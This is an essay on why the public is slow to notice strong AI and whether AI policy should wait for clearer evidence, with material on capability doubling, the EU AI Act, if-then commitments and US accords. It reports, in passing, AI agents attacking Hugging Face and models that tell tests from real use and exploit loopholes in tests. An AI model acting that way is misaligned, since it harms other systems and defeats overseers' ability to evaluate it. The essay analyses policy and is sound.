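
People have suggested several reasons why the public might be slow to notice strong AI, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

**Competing concerns.** Most people have little time for politics, and other problems are more pressing. Tomasik quotes I. J. Good's 1982 remark that "the urgent drives out the important" to explain why there was so little writing about ethical machines. In September 2019, 15% of Americans told Gallup that an economic problem was the country's most important. A year later, unemployment had more than doubled, but only 9% did, because the pandemic had displaced the economy as a concern. Since a recession and mass unemployment can slip down the list, a technology that hasn't arrived yet easily can too. Competing concerns are the best supported of the explanations, and in 2026 Americans had a war, high prices and a bitterly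 contested government to think about.

**Science fiction.** Stories about machines that turn on their makers go back at least to *Frankenstein* in 1818. Tomasik suspects that they make the real danger easier to dismiss, as he did before he started reading about it in 2005. For some time afterwards he was embarrassed to mention the Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, because of its name. The association with science fiction may well have mattered among educated people in 2005, but it seems unlikely to matter as much now, when 77% say they are concerned about a risk to humanity. Films may even have helped by making the idea familiar.

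Failed predictions are probably not a major reason for the public to ignore forecasts of human-level AI. Simon and Minsky expected it within a generation and were wrong, which could reasonably make people doubt later forecasts. But if that doubt were widespread, the public should give late dates, and it gives earlier ones than experts. The failures may have affected researchers more, since they were more likely to remember them. This might help explain the many "never" votes at the Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006.

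**Underestimating exponential growth.** In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend several series of numbers by intuition. One series was a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so after another five years the index should be around 22,000. Adding the latest increase of 93 each year would give 613. It was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give an answer less than a tenth of the right one. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

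The same habit would mislead someone who followed METR's time horizons. The 50% horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. Adding another 11 hours gives 23 hours by February 2027, while doubling every four months gives 96. If progress stalls, 23 hours will be the better forecast. The habit of adding could explain why the public, and many experts, underestimated test scores, but it can't explain the early dates for human-level AI.

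**The issue-attention cycle.** In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in many problems goes through five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Some dramatic event makes people discover it, and they feel confident that society can solve it.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
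4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or afraid to think about it.
5. Another problem takes its place, though interest may briefly return from time to time.

He thought this was most likely when a problem hurt only a minority, when solving it would threaten arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and when the problem was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Strong AI fits the second condition well. It also fits the first before it arrives, since few people have suffered from it yet. It fits the third badly because the subject is dramatic.

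The record so far only partly matches the cycle. Concern jumped after ChatGPT, as in stage two, but it hadn't fallen back by 2025. People may stay worried about something they no longer follow closely. Data centres may also hold attention longer than most issues because residents get an electricity bill every month. Whether AI is still an issue at the next election will be a better test, because the novelty will have worn off by then, though the bills may be the same.

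Downs thought a wave of public attention could have lasting benefits, because governments create agencies and laws while interest is high, and these keep working afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency, set up in 1970, still exists, although only 1% of Americans now name the environment as the top problem. A society can therefore prepare for something few people think about, provided it created lasting agencies or laws during an earlier wave of attention.

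### What outsiders cannot see

Even people who want to follow AI can't readily follow the most advanced systems, because these are usually internal models. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and the earliest of the three internal models it covered had finished training in July. Even someone who read the assessment that day learned about that model three or four months after its training ended.

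If time horizons double every four months, someone who judges AI by products four months behind the best internal models sees half the true horizon, or a quarter if the lag is eight months. They might follow the news carefully and understand exponential growth, and still underestimate what already exists.

Companies can also be slow to disclose what they have done. OpenAI took about three weeks to confirm that it had resumed training in October 2026, during which outsiders could have believed that the pause was still in force. Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed a week to trace it to its own agents. A law requiring prompt disclosure would shorten the first kind of delay but not the second, which depends on how well the company monitors its own systems.

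There are decent reasons for some delay in informing the public. An organisation with a security flaw needs time to fix it before anyone publishes the details, and a hurried account may be wrong. Delays of weeks or months matter little if strong AI is decades away, but they matter a great deal if the crucial developments take place within a single year.

### Late for what

The public has noticed AI. Ordinary Americans expected strong AI sooner than the experts did, though many of them may have been guessing. Voters have also punished politicians within a year of a problem reaching their town. But their attention to strong AI lags. It is rarely the first thing on anyone's mind, and the measures voters have passed mostly concern water, noise and electricity. In a Sentience Institute survey, 63% of Americans said they would support a ban on smarter-than-human AI, but Congress didn't pass one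 in the next three years.

How much this matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. The next Congress will sit until January 2029, and there is no regular federal election in 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive that year, Americans have already chosen the Congress that will have to deal with it, and most of them chose it for other reasons. If the expert panel's date of 2050 is closer to correct, they will have about a dozen more federal elections in which to make AI an issue.

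## Whether preparation can wait for clearer evidence

If human-level AI is decades away, people can wait to see what the machines are like before writing rules for them, but they can't if it arrives next year. They have to decide whether to wait without knowing how much time they have.

### The case for waiting

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years off, too far away for him to know "how to productively work on that". Fortune (2016) reports that he didn't object to committees on the subject, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

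Ng was making two claims, that the danger is distant and that early work on it would be useless. The second matters more than it seems. Suppose early preparation costs 1 unit, being unprepared would cost 100, and *p* is the chance that the danger arrives too soon for later work to deal with it. If early work would prevent a fraction *f* of the harm, it is worth doing when

p × f × 100 > 1

A 2% chance of danger is enough to justify early work that would prevent half the harm, but even certain danger would barely justify work that would prevent only 1% of the harm. So someone who thinks strong AI is likely soon can still agree with Ng if they think nobody yet knows what to do about it.

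The history of AI gives reason to expect early work to focus on the wrong techniques or organisations. In *AI timelines and strategies*, Constantin (2015) noted that each boom in AI had centred on a few techniques that later ran into limits. Someone preparing for strong AI in 1985 might have written safety standards for expert systems, which would be little use for language models. Constantin also expected that if strong AI was decades away, an organisation that didn't exist yet would build it. OpenAI's founders announced their company four months after she wrote this, and Anthropic followed in 2021, so anyone who spent early 2015 winning over the industry's leading companies would have missed both.

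Early rules can also do harm that is hard to undo. A licence costing $10 million a year would hardly affect a company with billions in sales, but it would shut out most start-ups, and the large company would then have a reason to defend the rule. Sarma and colleagues point out that this harm is easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. They add that if the imagined catastrophe is bad enough, the same reasoning can justify almost any precaution.

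False alarms also reduce trust. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but people who remember it may take the next warning less seriously.

Tomasik thought early work on AI policy probably had some value, but not an astronomical amount, because he expected others to "pick up the slack" later. He also quoted Stuart Russell, who expected control to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion. Considering what others will do later is a sensible way for one person to decide how to spend their time. It works less well as advice to a whole society, because if everyone leaves the problem for later, nobody starts the work that takes longest.

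### Why the evidence may come too late

Russell didn't think people should wait. In a 2014 article for The Independent with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, he used the comparison with arriving aliens that Yudkowsky later borrowed. In TIME's retelling of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and get an out-of-office reply.

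The comparison shows that distance in time alone isn't a good reason to wait, but it assumes the arrival that Ng doubted, since the aliens have said they are coming. Russell's direct answer to Ng in the same book is better. He compared AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI research, so it is reasonable to ask what would happen if it succeeded.

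Waiting also runs into a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets around trams cheaply, but people didn't know what cars would do to it. By 1970 the effects were clear, but millions of people lived in suburbs they could only reach by car. AI has become harder to steer in a similar way. When Tomasik wrote in 2014, there was hardly any AI lobby, but AI interest groups now spend heavily on elections.

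*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, describes a related problem for policymakers, the *evidence dilemma*. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Evidence about AI can also date quickly. The report came out in February 2026, drew on work published before December 2025, and said that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, models were completing three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

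Waiting doesn't always bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. People who ask for evidence can still be sincere, and Ng gave his reasons openly. Casper and colleagues respond to the dilemma by arguing that the first rules should produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules and find substantial room for improvement in the EU and all six countries they examined, including the United States, China and the UK. A duty to report accidents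 is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because the reports would help to show that it is small.

### Sixty-four months

How long people can safely wait depends on how long preparation takes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues. That is 64 months. At the older and newer doubling times of METR's horizons, seven months and four, that allows

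64 ÷ 7 ≈ 9 doublings, and 64 ÷ 4 = 16 doublings

The table shows how much a capability would grow at each pace over this and other periods.

| Period | Length | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI Act's proposal to enforcement | 64 months | 565 times | 65,536 times |
| From ChatGPT's release to enforcement | 44 months | 78 times | 2,048 times |
| A proposed freeze on US state AI laws | 36 months | 35 times | 512 times |
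| From the White House accord to its first minimum standards | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |

The true figure for the AI Act probably lies between the two columns. If the doubling time was seven months until the end of 2023 and four after that, the horizon doubled about 12 times, growing roughly 5,000-fold. Danger doesn't rise in proportion to the horizon, but the systems that existed when lawmakers finished the Act were very different from the ones they had in mind when they began.

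Both sides can claim the AI Act as an example. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models, so it did aim at the wrong systems. But lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and then taken the same 64 months, enforcement would have started in March 2028, 19 months later than under the actual timetable. On that assumption, starting early was still better than waiting to draft a better-aimed proposal.

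The freeze in the table would have stopped American states from passing certain AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He supports early regulation, but his objection also applies to any rule that lawmakers can't easily revise, including the kind he favours.

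### Promises that depend on a test

A compromise is to decide now what to do later. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before continuing work if a model shows a certain ability. For example, if a model could really help a novice make a biological weapon, the company would have to secure it against theft and misuse before continuing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that such commitments, and rules requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release, might reduce the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary.

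The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If a capability doubles every *D* months and the safeguards take *L* months to build, then

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L/D)

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the safeguards take 12 months to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the trigger for starting that work must be set at 250 hours. If testers check only every six months, the trigger must be about 88 hours, because a model could pass it just after a check. For a response as slow as the AI Act, the trigger would be under two minutes, which GPT-4 had passed in 2023. Even at the seven-month pace, it would be about three and a half hours, roughly GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. Triggers can therefore work for measures that a company can take in months, but a government that waits for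 one before drafting a law will probably be late.

Someone also has to be able to tell when a model has reached the trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink any plan that assumes human-level AI will arrive late once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If METR's horizons keep doubling every four months, models would complete half of two-week tasks by about January 2027. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so models could reach that point without anyone being able to prove it.

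Another reason Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" is that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. They would rather use such results as prompts to think again. That avoids committing a government to a response that no longer makes sense, but a prompt is also much easier to ignore than a trip wire.

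Company promises have proved fragile too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had weakened this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a pause gives the world little extra time if a rival carries on. But the pledge now lapses when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic still delayed a training run in November 2026, so weakening the pledge hasn't stopped it from pausing, but outsiders have less to hold it to.

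The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no such trigger. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a board committee makes sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also does not specify what the auditors have to test.

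In early December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor may start a month before it has agreed standards to check against. Still, four months from signature to standards is very fast compared with the AI Act, and the work would be useful to any regulator who later made it compulsory.

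Some proposed laws use training compute as the trigger. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, so this trigger gives more warning than a test of the finished model. But a fixed threshold misses more models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 1.57 times every year, the rate Patel and Han measured, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need only about 10^25 in five years, and the law would not cover its developer.

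### What was ready before the incidents

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several kinds of preparation already existed. Companies had safety frameworks, Britain had run a government institute for testing AI since 2023, and the international reports had summarised the science twice. Nearly all of this produces information. The EU's enforcement powers are an exception, but they began 20 days after the attack ended. They also mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a developer only tests or uses itself.

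The United States had less in place, partly because its politicians disagreed about who should act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the Utah Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

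In June the president set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity abilities. If so, this would be a rare case of a government responding to a capability before a serious accident.

Much more happened after the attack. Developers paused some of their training, the companies signed the accord, and Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due in about February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that pressure from some federal agencies also grew after the breaches, and cites the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies. The investigation may not be a clear example, since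 Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

None of this gives the US government a general power to stop a dangerous model, but a draft Senate bill would. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Whether it passes depends on the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That isn't impossible, since *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks.

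Tomasik's prediction has therefore come partly true. Society did take on some of the neglected work as AI became more prominent, but it started with measures that were quick and voluntary. Most of the measures that take years and bind companies against their will are still drafts.

### Five years or eighty

Suppose strong AI arrives at the end of 2031. A law proposed in January 2027 that took as long as the AI Act would come into force in May 2032, a few months too late. Constantin assumed that a basic research programme on AI safety takes 10 to 20 years, so one that started now would finish between 2037 and 2047. Only work that is already under way, or that takes months, could help in time. That includes compulsory accident reporting, access to internal models for outside testers, and the existing American bills. Waiting two years for clearer evidence would use up two of the five years left.

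If strong AI is eighty years away, governments have time to pass fifteen laws in succession, even if each takes as long as the AI Act. Ng's argument is then a good one, because detailed rules for today's models would be obsolete long before they mattered. Constantin thought research could also wait if strong AI was more than a century away. If it was closer than that but still distant, she recommended putting safety ideas into textbooks so that they would survive the periods when AI was out of fashion. On an eighty-year timeline, the people who will build strong AI may not have been born yet, and they will probably never read a safety framework that a company published in 2026.

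Governments can prepare without choosing one of these dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as training officials to understand AI, building the capacity to test it, and setting up ways for countries to coordinate. Help for workers who lose their jobs can wait until the losses appear, but governments need to start on the payment system earlier because it takes years to build. For binding rules, they can follow Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. A law that requires audits and expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it would be a fairly small burden if strong AI is eighty years away. The renewal would also give lawmakers a chance to strengthen the law in time if strong AI is only five years away.
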